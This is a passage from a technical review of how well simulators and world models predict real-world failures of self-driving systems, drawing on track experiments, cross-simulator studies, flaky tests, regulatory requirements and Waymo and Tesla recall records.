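### Comparing generated futures with real ones

Testers can statistically measure part of the gap between generated worlds and the real one, though not for an individual invented scene. Oefinger and colleagues call the gap immeasurable because a world model produces futures that nobody recorded. In *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven world models up to two seconds of video from each of 200 real drives. Each model generated 16 possible continuations, and the researchers compared quantities such as the distance to the car ahead with what had really happened.

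If a model produces each future as often as it would occur in reality, the real outcome is equally likely to take any place when it is sorted with the 16 generated values. It should therefore lie below or above all 16 in 2/17 of cases (11.8%). It did so in 28% to 61% of cases, depending on the model. In one scene the car ahead braked, but it did not brake in any of the 16 continuations from Orbis 2, the best of the eleven models on this measure. Some models produced futures that were too similar to one another, and others shifted them all in one direction. The largest shifts were in the motion of the car carrying the camera.

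A developer could not estimate the real crash rate by counting crashes in these continuations. However, the findings do not apply directly to OmniDreams, which was not among the eleven models in the study. Those models had to predict the movements of all road users, while OmniDreams receives them from the simulator. The comparison also covers only futures that followed from what human drivers did, so it cannot measure errors after unusual actions.

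*Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check of OmniDreams, using it to test a driving network on 90 four-second events from a drive through a city centre. The network planned the next four seconds from real images and from simulated ones. The two plans ended a median of 0.15 metres apart, and the network's decisions to go or stop agreed in 99.0% of frames. This is good evidence of OmniDreams's fidelity on short runs close to the recorded path.

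Zhu and colleagues' second check was weaker. They replayed the human driver's path in the simulation, and it completed all 90 events without a failure. But the replayed path does not depend on the images, so it would have completed the events even if the video had been badly wrong. They did not repeat the events with a real vehicle, and neither NVIDIA's publication nor Waymo's reports a comparison with real-vehicle tests of the same events.

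Studies of robot arms have compared results in world models with results in reality. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that eight control systems ranked in nearly the same order in its world model as on a real-world leaderboard. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, although scores were slightly higher in simulation. In tests of self-driving cars, an error in that direction would make a system look safer than it is. The starting positions in that study came from the simulator's training distribution, so the results may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that a simulator tuned on familiar control systems may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

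### The admissibility ladder

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels that a world model should pass before developers use its results as evidence of safety. They adapted them from established methods for judging conventional simulators, and each level requires the ones below it:

- L0, generation quality: the video looks realistic and remains stable over time.
- L1, action-robust: different commands lead to correspondingly different videos.
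- L2, envelope-declared: the developer states the conditions and the length of run for which the model is valid, and checks its reactions there against real behaviour. The simulator detects and refuses inputs outside these limits.
- L3, failure-attributable: the developer can tell whether the world model or the driving system caused a failure.
- L4, verdict-transfer-validated: within the stated limits, results in simulation correlate with results in reality.

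The researchers tried the lower levels on two openly available models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They used 400 clips from nuScenes, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. Each model received a command, such as a curve to the left, and generated a video. A separate network then estimated from the video which manoeuvre the car had made and what path it had taken.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
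| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Share of commanded manoeuvres followed | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Share of runs ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Longest run with an average distance of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista had the better video score, but Epona followed commands better. Both models matched the commanded manoeuvre more often than the one time in eight expected from guessing, but Epona still carried out the wrong manoeuvre almost half the time. Both were poor at starting and stopping, and a model that does not stop the car on command is of little use for testing an emergency brake.

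The researchers set the limit at 1.8 metres, half the width of an American traffic lane, so that the car would stay in its lane. The limit is more lenient than it appears because it applies to the distance averaged over the whole run. If the error grows steadily from zero, it ends at twice the average, which would put Epona's car about 3.4 metres from its commanded position after 3.2 seconds. Part of that distance may be along the road instead of across it. The measurement also compares the generated path with the command, not with the motion of a real car, so it does not test the main requirement of L2.

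This comparison shows that the model with the better video score can be worse at following commands, but two models are too few to establish a general relationship between video quality and control. Vista and Epona also differ in design, training data and size, and the researchers scored Vista on videos that others had released but generated Epona's themselves. The difference in FVD is only about 5%, although Vista's lead was clearer on a related score that is more sensitive to faults in motion (51.6 against 86.1). Following commands well also does not guarantee realistic futures. In Liu and colleagues' test, the real outcome fell outside all the continuations about equally often for Epona (49.5%) and Vista (51.2%).

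Oefinger and colleagues did not test L3 or L4 and have not yet established whether the five levels are sufficient or in the right order. L3 requires records of real failures, which are scarce. L4 requires results for the same driving systems in simulation and in reality. NVIDIA's comparison with NuRec does not meet that requirement because both sets of results come from simulators.

### Finding failures without certifying safety

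A developer can use a world model that has not passed the upper levels to look for failures, because the images do not have to be exact. Waymo argues that its cars should meet an elephant or a lorry facing the wrong way in simulation long before they meet one on the road, and NVIDIA makes a similar case for rare and dangerous scenes. If the car fails to slow down for a large animal in several generated scenes, engineers have a reason to investigate. They can recreate the situation on a test track with a dummy, or search recordings for similar scenes.

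Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows how a failure in generated video can lead engineers to a fault that they can confirm without generated video. After one kind of additional training, their driving network's score on recorded drives rose from 0.784 to 0.809, but in OmniDreams its success rate fell from 84.4% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 7.8% to 12.2%. They then kept the camera images fixed and varied only the network's speed input. The network planned to start 0.70 m/s faster than its current speed, and in a closed-loop test it repeated this error every time it made a new plan. Such an error barely affected the score on recorded drives. The network had already been 0.64 m/s too fast before the additional training, so this fault does not fully explain the extra collisions.

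The search needs a lot of computing. On the same graphics processor, each run with generated video took Zhu and colleagues 17 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds for a method that reused the recorded images. NVIDIA also acknowledges that OmniDreams needs much more computing than a reconstruction. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore try fewer scenes with generated video, and may prefer to use it only where recordings and reconstructions cannot supply the scene.

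Waymo also suggests using its model to check whether a car that yielded could safely have driven more confidently. This use requires much stronger evidence than a search for failures, because engineers would respond to a passed test by making the car more assertive. If the generated drivers give way more readily than real ones, a manoeuvre that looks safe in the simulation could cause a crash on the road.

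## Repeating simulated tests with physical vehicles, and what regulators require

A developer can check the result of a simulated test by staging the same scene with a real vehicle. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this with a full-size car at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in Concord, California (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020).

### A hesitating pedestrian at GoMentum Station

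The team first made a digital copy of part of the site. They drove around the site recording lidar scans, camera images and positions, and turned the lidar points into a surface that included the bumps and cracks in the road. They covered this surface with textures from tens of thousands of photographs and loaded it into LGSVL, the simulator that Rong and colleagues describe. The simulated car and the real one used the same detailed map.

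The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running version 3.5 of Apollo, an older release of the driving system that Pham and colleagues tested. The car had three cameras, but Apollo's networks detected obstacles from the lidar data. The experiment is therefore evidence about simulated lidar data more than about rendered camera images.

In the test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian steps into the road, stops, and then walks on. A Scenic program fixed the starting positions and drew three values at random. The pedestrian set off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walked 4 to 7 metres before stopping, and waited for 1 to 3 seconds. The specification was

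G(dist > 2.5 m)

where dist is the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side only 0.95 metres. A pedestrian standing half a metre in front of the bumper therefore counts as safe, and one standing 1.5 metres from the door counts as unsafe.

The researchers ran 1,294 simulations, of which about 2% violated the specification. They plotted the results and chose seven cases to test on the track. Two were failures, three were marginal passes with values similar to those of failed cases, and two were robust passes surrounded by other passes. They left out a group of failures with late-starting pedestrians because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

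On the track, a motor pulled a dummy with moving limbs across the road on a low platform. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so a person started it when a countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half-day for about 25 runs. The team reported 23 of them:

| Case | Minimum distance in simulation (m) | Track runs | Minimum distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
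|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 | 4 | 2.06–6.19 | 2 |
| Failure 2 | 1.91 | 4 | 1.58–3.24 | 3 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 2 | 7.20–7.89 | 0 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 5 | 3.40–14.38 | 0 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 3 | 1.94–6.36 | 1 |
| Robust 1 | 5.45 | 3 | 2.79–8.50 | 0 |
| Robust 2 | 5.95 | 2 | 6.36–9.00 | 0 |

Tests that failed in simulation led to unsafe driving in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), including one collision with the dummy. Those that passed in simulation led to safe driving in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%). The exception was a marginal case in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

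### How much 23 runs can establish

If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 24% to 91% for the share of simulated failures that recur, and 68% to 99.8% for the share of simulated passes that stay safe. All five runs of the robust cases were safe, which is still compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 45%.

The true uncertainty is larger because the 23 runs repeat only seven cases. Both cases that failed in simulation produced at least one unsafe run on the track, but two out of two is compatible with any recurrence rate above 22%. One of the five cases that passed in simulation also produced an unsafe run, which gives an interval of 0.5% to 72%. The researchers picked the cases by hand, all from one junction and one kind of encounter.

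The results still suggest that the simulator had some predictive value. If the simulated outcomes were unrelated to safety on the track, there would be a less than 1% chance that at least five of the six unsafe runs were among the eight runs of the failure cases. This calculation also treats the runs as independent.

Part of the disagreement may come from the simulated results. Failure 1 missed the required distance by only 0.27 metres and was labelled a failure based on a single simulation. The simulated car did not drive exactly the same way each time, so another simulation of that case might have passed.

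### What caused the failures and mismatches

Fremont and colleagues replayed the track recordings to find probable causes for the six unsafe runs. They attributed four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass. In another run, Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Only the collision involved perception. Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The car braked, then repeatedly crept forward until it hit the dummy.

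The collision happened in a case that had also failed in simulation, so the two verdicts agreed. The verdicts differed in four other runs. The researchers attributed the unsafe run of the marginal case to planning and gave no cause for the three safe runs of the failure cases, so they traced none of the differences to perception. They reported causes only for the track runs, so the simulated car may have failed for different reasons from the real one.

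To measure the gap more precisely, the team simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the dummy's actual timing from that run. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation, in metres or seconds, between two timed paths. The simulated and real paths were 5.1 to 10.9 apart, while repeated simulations of the same run were 1.1 to 3.7 apart. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not reproduce the effect of a slight uphill slope.

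The largest safety margin among the seven chosen cases was 3.45 metres, which was smaller than all four differences between simulation and track. Even the robust passes were therefore too close to the limit for a guarantee, and the researchers agreed that their simulator was not accurate enough to provide one.

A staged pedestrian also leaves out much of what makes real pedestrians difficult. The dummy is designed to look like a person to the sensors, but it moves in a straight line at a constant speed and does not react to the car. When the car creeps forward, a real person might step back or conclude that it is about to drive on. One dummy also can't show how well the network detects people of different sizes, in different clothes or pushing a bicycle.

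### Small-scale cars

Crashing a small car on an indoor track costs little, so researchers can repeat many more tests. For *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella used a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale electric car, and built a simulated copy of the car and its 11-metre track. One of three networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur or Epoch) steered the car along the middle of the road.

They trained each of the three networks twice, once on 30 laps of real driving and once on 30 laps in the simulator. All six versions then completed 50 laps in the environment they were trained in without leaving the track. Each comparison is therefore between two separately trained networks of the same design, rather than one trained network tested in both environments. It measures how well the whole process of training and testing in simulation matches the same process in reality.

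The researchers then altered the camera images while the car drove. They used 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, each at five levels. With three networks, this gave 285 combinations, and they ran each one once in simulation and once on the physical track. They scored each run by whether the car left the track, whether it recovered, and how early in the lap it failed.

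The score was the same in both environments for 165 combinations (58%). It was worse on the real track for 76 (27%) and worse in simulation for 44 (15%). The number of laps without any failure was similar, with 88 in simulation and 79 in reality. The main difference was how often the car failed to recover after leaving the track, which happened in 152 simulated laps and 191 real ones.

Simulation gave false confidence more often here than at GoMentum. Of the 86 combinations that the researchers counted as passing in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the physical track. The researchers also estimated each network's uncertainty during these simulated runs by switching off random parts of it and measuring how much the steering angle varied. Repeating only the more uncertain half on the track would have exposed 21 of the 25 failures. Stocco and colleagues reported the other four as 5% missed failures,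 which is their share of all 86 combinations, but they make up 16% of the physical failures. In all four, the car left the track and did not recover.

Deliberate attacks gave the opposite result. The researchers calculated a pattern to push the steering to one side and added it to every image. The attack did more damage in simulation in 16 of 36 combinations, and more damage in reality in none. They suggested that noise in real images weakens such patterns. But they added the pattern digitally in both environments, so the result does not show how well a pattern painted on a real road would work. The artificial fog has the same limitation, because an image filter does not scatter light as real fog does.

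A small car also moves differently from a large one. The Donkey Car's top speed of 1.4 metres per second corresponds to about 80 km/h, scaled by length. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², it stops in 0.2 metres, or about 3 metres at full scale, while a real car at 80 km/h needs 50 metres. A small car can therefore recover from a late reaction that would cause a crash at full size. The track had no traffic, and the networks only had to follow a road. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that physical tests on scaled cars do not by themselves show that a result transfers to full-size vehicles. The Cam2Sim study used a full-size car, but the car never failed on the real street.

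### Similar steering, different driving

In the Donkey Car study, steering angles did not differ significantly between simulation and reality when the images were unaltered. However, the car's position on the road did differ significantly, and the real car followed a less smooth path. A developer who compared only the steering angles would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

The physical car could not measure its own position, so Stocco and colleagues trained another network to estimate it from the camera images. They trained it on simulated images that CycleGAN had made to look real, labelled with the exact positions from the simulator. On real images with known positions, the estimates were off by an average of 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the track's width.

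In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop tests of three steering networks, using 90 scenarios in the commercial simulator PreScan. In the open-loop test, a network passed if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

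| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Passed only open-loop | Passed only closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 |

The open-loop and closed-loop tests disagreed in 46% to 63% of scenarios, depending on the network. Across all three networks, 150 of the 194 scenarios that passed the open-loop test (77%) failed the closed-loop test, compared with 83% of all scenarios, so an open-loop pass gave almost no assurance. An open-loop failure was much more informative, since 74 of the 76 scenarios that failed the open-loop test also failed the closed-loop test. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree in every image, but the errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

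The open-loop limit may have been too lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues calculated that an error of 2.5 degrees moves a car sideways by a metre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, which is correct if the car travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course. But turning the front wheels 2.5 degrees too far makes the car follow a curve, and a car with 2.7 metres between its axles would drift about 4 metres in that time. The researchers reported that halving the limit did not change their conclusion, and they found no set of conditions under which the two tests agreed with more than 71% accuracy.

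Their closed-loop tests ran only in the simulator. The tests show that frame-by-frame agreement between real and rendered images cannot establish that a car will drive the same way with both, but they do not measure how PreScan differs from a real road.

### One pedestrian detector in two simulators

Developers without a test track can at least repeat a test in a different simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) ran the same tests in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, on PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians. A car drove along a straight road while a pedestrian crossed from the right. The researchers varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed, and kept the scene as bare as possible to help the two versions match.

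In each simulator, a search program produced 400 dangerous scenarios, in which the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian. A scenario counted as a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. The researchers then ran each set in the other simulator.

Only 78 of the 229 violations in PreScan (34%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of the 236 in Pro-SiVIC (90%) recurred in PreScan. In 106 of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur, the car and the pedestrian moved differently in Pro-SiVIC and no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, the encounter was still dangerous but PeVi detected the pedestrian. There were also 38 scenarios in which PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed them in Pro-SiVIC.

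The two simulators had different sensor models and different pedestrians, a man in PreScan and a woman in Pro-SiVIC, whose clothes and arm movements also differed. Borg and colleagues could not separate the effects of these differences. They also had no real drives to compare with, so their study does not show which simulator was more accurate. The only conclusion about PeVi that held in both simulators was that it failed at speeds above 72 km/h. An engineer using only one simulator would also have found patterns that did not hold in the other, and might have redesigned the system around them.

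To deal with this disagreement between simulators, *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combines the results of two general-purpose simulators and gives priority to failures on which they agree. For lane keeping, the combination predicted failures on a digital twin better than either simulator alone. The digital twin was also a simulation, so this improvement is not evidence about real cars. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) justifies the approach on the grounds that a verdict shared by two simulators should be more reliable than one on which they differ. Combining simulators helps against errors peculiar to one of them, but not against errors common to both, such as a lens that is always clean.

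### Tests that change their verdict when repeated

The same test can give different results even when repeated in the same simulator. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the test or the system. LGSVL's physics is deterministic, but in the GoMentum study Apollo or its connection to the simulator still made repeated simulations differ. Game engines can also make results vary because they run many calculations in parallel, and these can finish in a different order each time.

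In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeated 220 standard CARLA scenarios with the driving system TransFuser++. The verdict changed between runs in 43.6% of the scenarios, and collisions with other vehicles were among the results most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, the verdict changed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. This difference cannot be attributed to the simulator alone, because the MetaDrive tests used a different driving system and easier scenarios without pedestrians.

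Such percentages also depend on how often the researchers repeat each test. If a car crashes in 10% of runs of a scenario, the chance of seeing both a crash and a crash-free run is 27% with three runs and 65% with ten. Flakiness can be much rarer in other setups. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. The researchers discarded these tests, which makes a dataset cleaner but can remove the scenarios in which the car is closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

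Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that flaky verdicts are common in two open-source simulators and affect searches that use random choices. If scores vary between runs, a search keeps some scenes that scored low only by chance and will pass when an engineer reruns them.

Flaky tests make it harder to measure the reality gap. If a scenario fails in half of its simulated runs and half of its real ones, the simulator matches the real failure rate, but a single simulated run and a single real run will still disagree half the time. Comparing failure rates avoids this error, but estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 runs. Each run at GoMentum took 10 to 15 minutes, so testing one scenario that many times would take 16 to 24 hours.

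### What regulators and standards ask for

Regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence for an automated vehicle if the manufacturer also provides evidence about the simulator. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the international forum for vehicle rules, calls this check a credibility assessment in its guidelines for validating automated driving systems. The assessment covers what the simulation tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their models and code are correct, whether the people using them have the necessary skills, and whether the tools suit the system and its operational design domain. The guidelines combine simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in use.

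The guidelines are not binding, but EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, contains a very similar assessment. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must document the tools' assumptions and known limits, record where their data came from, and validate their results against physical tests. The approval authority can audit this evidence and run its own tests.

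Neither text sets a numerical limit for sensor fidelity, such as a maximum error in the brightness of an image or in the number of lidar points. The manufacturer chooses the measures and the required accuracy and has to justify both. This is reasonable because the necessary fidelity varies so much with the network and the claim, but it leaves much to the authority's judgement. At GoMentum, for example, a manufacturer could have chosen the minimum distance to the pedestrian as its measure. An authority would then have had to decide whether a simulator that predicted 5.85 metres was accurate enough when the distance in one real run was 1.94 metres.

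The texts also have no separate rules for learned simulators such as neural reconstructions and world models. The general requirements still apply, and the duty to record where data came from would naturally extend to training data. But some of the recommended checks suit conventional software better. An engineer can compare a braking model with an exact solution, but no exact solution exists for the appearance of a street at dusk, and a world model's code can be free of errors while its video leaves out a car. Validation therefore has to rely more on comparison with physical tests, as it does at the top of Oefinger and colleagues' admissibility ladder.

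The UNECE forum has also been preparing a binding UN regulation on automated driving systems and planned to vote on it in June 2026. New UN regulations take effect at least six months after the UN notifies participating countries, so this one would not be in force by October 2026 even if the forum approved it on schedule.

The international standard ISO 21448 deals mainly with which hazards to test. It covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera and neural network miss a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues noted, while it was still a candidate standard, that it recommended simulation for testing. The full standard was published in 2022. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, and calls for developers to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. It therefore treats the developer's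 list of scenarios as incomplete. Developers set and justify their own criteria for how much remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO 34502, also from 2022, provides a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios. It groups critical scenarios by whether the difficulty lies in perception (a low sun), the surrounding traffic (a car cutting in) or controlling the vehicle (a slippery road). A developer could use these groups to plan separate checks of a simulator's sensor models, traffic and vehicle physics. In the GoMentum and PeVi studies, errors in timing and movement mattered at least as much as errors in what the sensors received.

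## Evidence from road operation, engineers and literature reviews

Public roads produce scenes that nobody thought to include in a track test, and some of these end up in official records. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. A robotaxi company can carry out the recall by updating its own fleet's software.

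### A towed pickup and a utility pole

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, Arizona, a few minutes apart. A tow truck in the centre turn lane was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, so part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes an error in predicting the pickup's motion, not a failure to detect it.

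To include this scene, a test space needs variables for the angle between the towed vehicle and the one pulling it, and for how far the towed vehicle is from the path of the vehicle pulling it. The Scenic program for a car stopped at dusk kept that car within 5 degrees of the road's direction, so it could not have produced the pickup. A wider range of angles would not have been enough, because the error concerned motion. If every vehicle in a traffic model moves in the direction it faces, the model cannot produce a pickup that travels backwards and at an angle.

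The second collision suggests that the failure was repeatable, since another car with the same software made the same mistake in the same scene. It gives little evidence of how often such scenes occur. Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles autonomously by February 2024, according to its *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). If such an encounter happens once in 10 million miles, a simulation that samples encounters at their real frequency needs about 30 million miles for a 95% chance of including one. Waymo had installed corrected software in all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024, before it filed the report.

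A recall of 672 Waymo cars later that year comes closer to a perception failure. On 21 May 2024, a car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that together could cause such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
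- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision would do.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other objects stood nearby that the car would have avoided.

A tester can easily put a pole in a simulated alley and clear the space around it. The missing edge, however, is a property of the car's stored map, not of the scene, so the test space must also include map omissions. At least one test must also combine all three conditions. Four tests can cover every pair of values of three yes-or-no features but only four of the eight combinations, so a coverage measure based on pairs could reach 100% without any test that combined a pole in the roadway, no mapped edge and nothing else nearby. Waymo changed both the software and the map, and all affected cars had both updates by 6 June 2024.

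### A school bus and a flooded road

In two more recent recalls, Waymo's cars responded to the relevant part of the scene, but incorrectly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A test that only checks whether the network detects the bus in each image would not expose this fault. The test space would have to describe the whole stop, including how long the bus keeps its signals on. All affected cars had received new software by the time Waymo filed the report in December 2025.

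On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, but drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars. A test would need to include the depth of the water and the road's speed limit. Its specification would also have to require more than detecting the water or slowing down, because this car did both.

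Two months earlier, Waymo's announcement of its world model had included a generated flooded street, so the company could evidently produce such scenes. The public record does not show whether Waymo had tested its driving software in a scene like this, at what speed, or what it counted as a pass. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where its cars may drive. These restrictions narrow the operational design domain but do not improve the system's response. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May 2026.

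### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the case most like the stopped car at dusk. FSD is a camera-only driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including one in which the Tesla killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the agency had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. NHTSA (2026) estimated that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles. Just Auto reported that the agency was also examining whether six more crashes were related.

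FSD includes a program that monitors an assumption about the environment, that visibility is good enough for the cameras, and should warn the driver when it is not. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

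A test space for these crashes must include the sun's direction relative to the camera, the density of the fog or dust, and how suddenly it begins. The NIST stop-sign scenes varied the sun and the fog, but the researchers checked only whether the detectors found the sign. Testing the warning program requires another specification, such as alerting the driver a set number of seconds before reaching a hazard that the cameras can't detect. The renderer must also reproduce the effects of glare inside a lens.

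Tesla began developing an update to the warning program in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla said limitations in its data and labels prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes these limitations could have led to under-reporting.

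The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, the date of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for any reduced-visibility conditions it cannot recognize. It also asked for all tests and simulations related to the alleged defect. The answers could show whether Tesla had simulated such scenes before the crashes, but they may never become public. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, questioned how much the public can learn from redacted federal crash records.

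### What a crash record leaves open

None of these records shows whether the developer had simulated the scene before the vehicle encountered it. The recall form has fields for the defect, its cause, the events that led to the report and the remedy, but none for earlier tests. Both of Waymo's 2024 reports list the cause as "NR" ("not reported").

The same collision could therefore have any of four explanations. The developer may have left the crucial feature out of the test space, or included it but never tested the combination that led to the collision. The system may have passed in a simulation that was easier than the real road. Or it may have failed in simulation and the company judged the risk acceptable. Each explanation calls for a different fix. A better renderer would help only if the simulation was too easy, and a longer list of features would help only if the crucial feature was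 missing.

Recalls are also a biased sample, because they leave out the towed trucks that Waymo's cars passed safely and the faults that engineers found in simulation and fixed before release. They are good evidence that a particular feature can matter, but nobody can use them to calculate how often simulated tests miss a fault.

### Why engineers find perception difficult to simulate

Engineers know more about what their companies simulate. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each at a different company. They were testers, engineers, researchers and managers with 2 to 12 years of experience with autonomous driving, and they worked in Sweden, China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Belgium. Five of the companies were vehicle manufacturers. None of the nine worked in the United States,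 so the interviews do not show what happened before the American recalls.

The interviewees judged a simulator by whether it suited the purpose of the test. A simulator with simple graphics may be good enough to check whether a planner keeps its distance from other cars, because the planner needs only their positions and speeds, but it may be unsuitable for testing a camera network. A test run purely in software cannot reveal a delay in the car's computer or a hardware fault, so the engineers test for these by connecting physical hardware to the simulation or using a whole vehicle.

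They considered perception particularly hard to test because it depends on many environmental factors and its errors can affect planning and control. Two said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or hard to reproduce. Another said it is hard even to judge whether a synthetic image or lidar scan is realistic. These are opinions, and measurements do not always support them. At GoMentum, for example, the researchers traced none of the disagreements between simulation and track tests to perception.

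One engineer described a gap that better rendering would not close, between the network developers build and the version that runs in the car. Developers usually build a network with software such as PyTorch, then convert and shrink it to fit the car's computer. They may store its numbers with fewer digits, remove some of its connections, or train a smaller network to imitate it. The converted network can behave differently, so testing the original does not establish how the converted one will perform. The interviewees' companies repeat the simulated tests after adapting the network.

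Their main response to imperfect simulation is to combine several kinds of test. Eight of the nine described replacing parts of the simulation in stages, first with real software, then with real hardware and finally with a real vehicle. Engineers return to earlier stages as the software changes. They use simulation for large numbers of scenes and for dangerous ones, test tracks for real sensors under controlled conditions, and public roads for situations that the simulation may not represent. They also replay recorded drives and add new road data to their scenario collections. Some mentioned Gaussian splatting as a way to make images more realistic, but said materials, reflections and objects that change shape remain difficult.

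The engineers had no established method for deciding when the scenes were varied or realistic enough. They relied on requirements, coverage, accumulated mileage and experience. Two said that having too little time and equipment can limit the tests or force a team to accept known limitations, so the fourth history of a crash could occur in practice.

Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine interviewees through their own contacts, and they neither observed any tests nor inspected company records. They heard few new themes in the later interviews, but this may be because people from one professional network share the same views. The study can show how some engineers reason about fidelity, but not how common their practices are or whether those practices prevent crashes.

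### What researchers use as the real reference

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed published research, most of it academic. They searched the Scopus database in May 2026 and selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications, including only peer-reviewed work in English from 2018 onwards that measures the reality gap or aims to reduce it. Of the 235 studies, 179 (76%) aim to reduce the gap and 222 (94%) report some form of validation or measurement.

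The second figure covers very different kinds of evidence. Only 132 studies (56%) directly compare simulation with reality or match the two in some way. Some of the others report how well a detector performs after training on improved images, which is not evidence that the images are good tests. Eighty-nine studies test no driving system or component. These may show that a simulated lidar scan resembles a real one, but not whether the remaining differences would change a test result.

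Perception is the most common single topic, and 84 studies address no other aspect of the gap. Cameras are the specific subject of 56 studies, 30 of which report no physical equipment and so rely on simulation or existing data. The reviewers also recorded what kind of reference each study used for comparison. For each part of a driving test, the table gives the most common source among studies whose method includes that part.

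| Part of the test | Studies that include it | Most frequent reference | Studies using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road and conditions | 224 | recorded data | 98 (44%) |
| Other road users | 195 | recorded data | 89 (46%) |
| Perception | 184 | recorded data | 73 (40%) |
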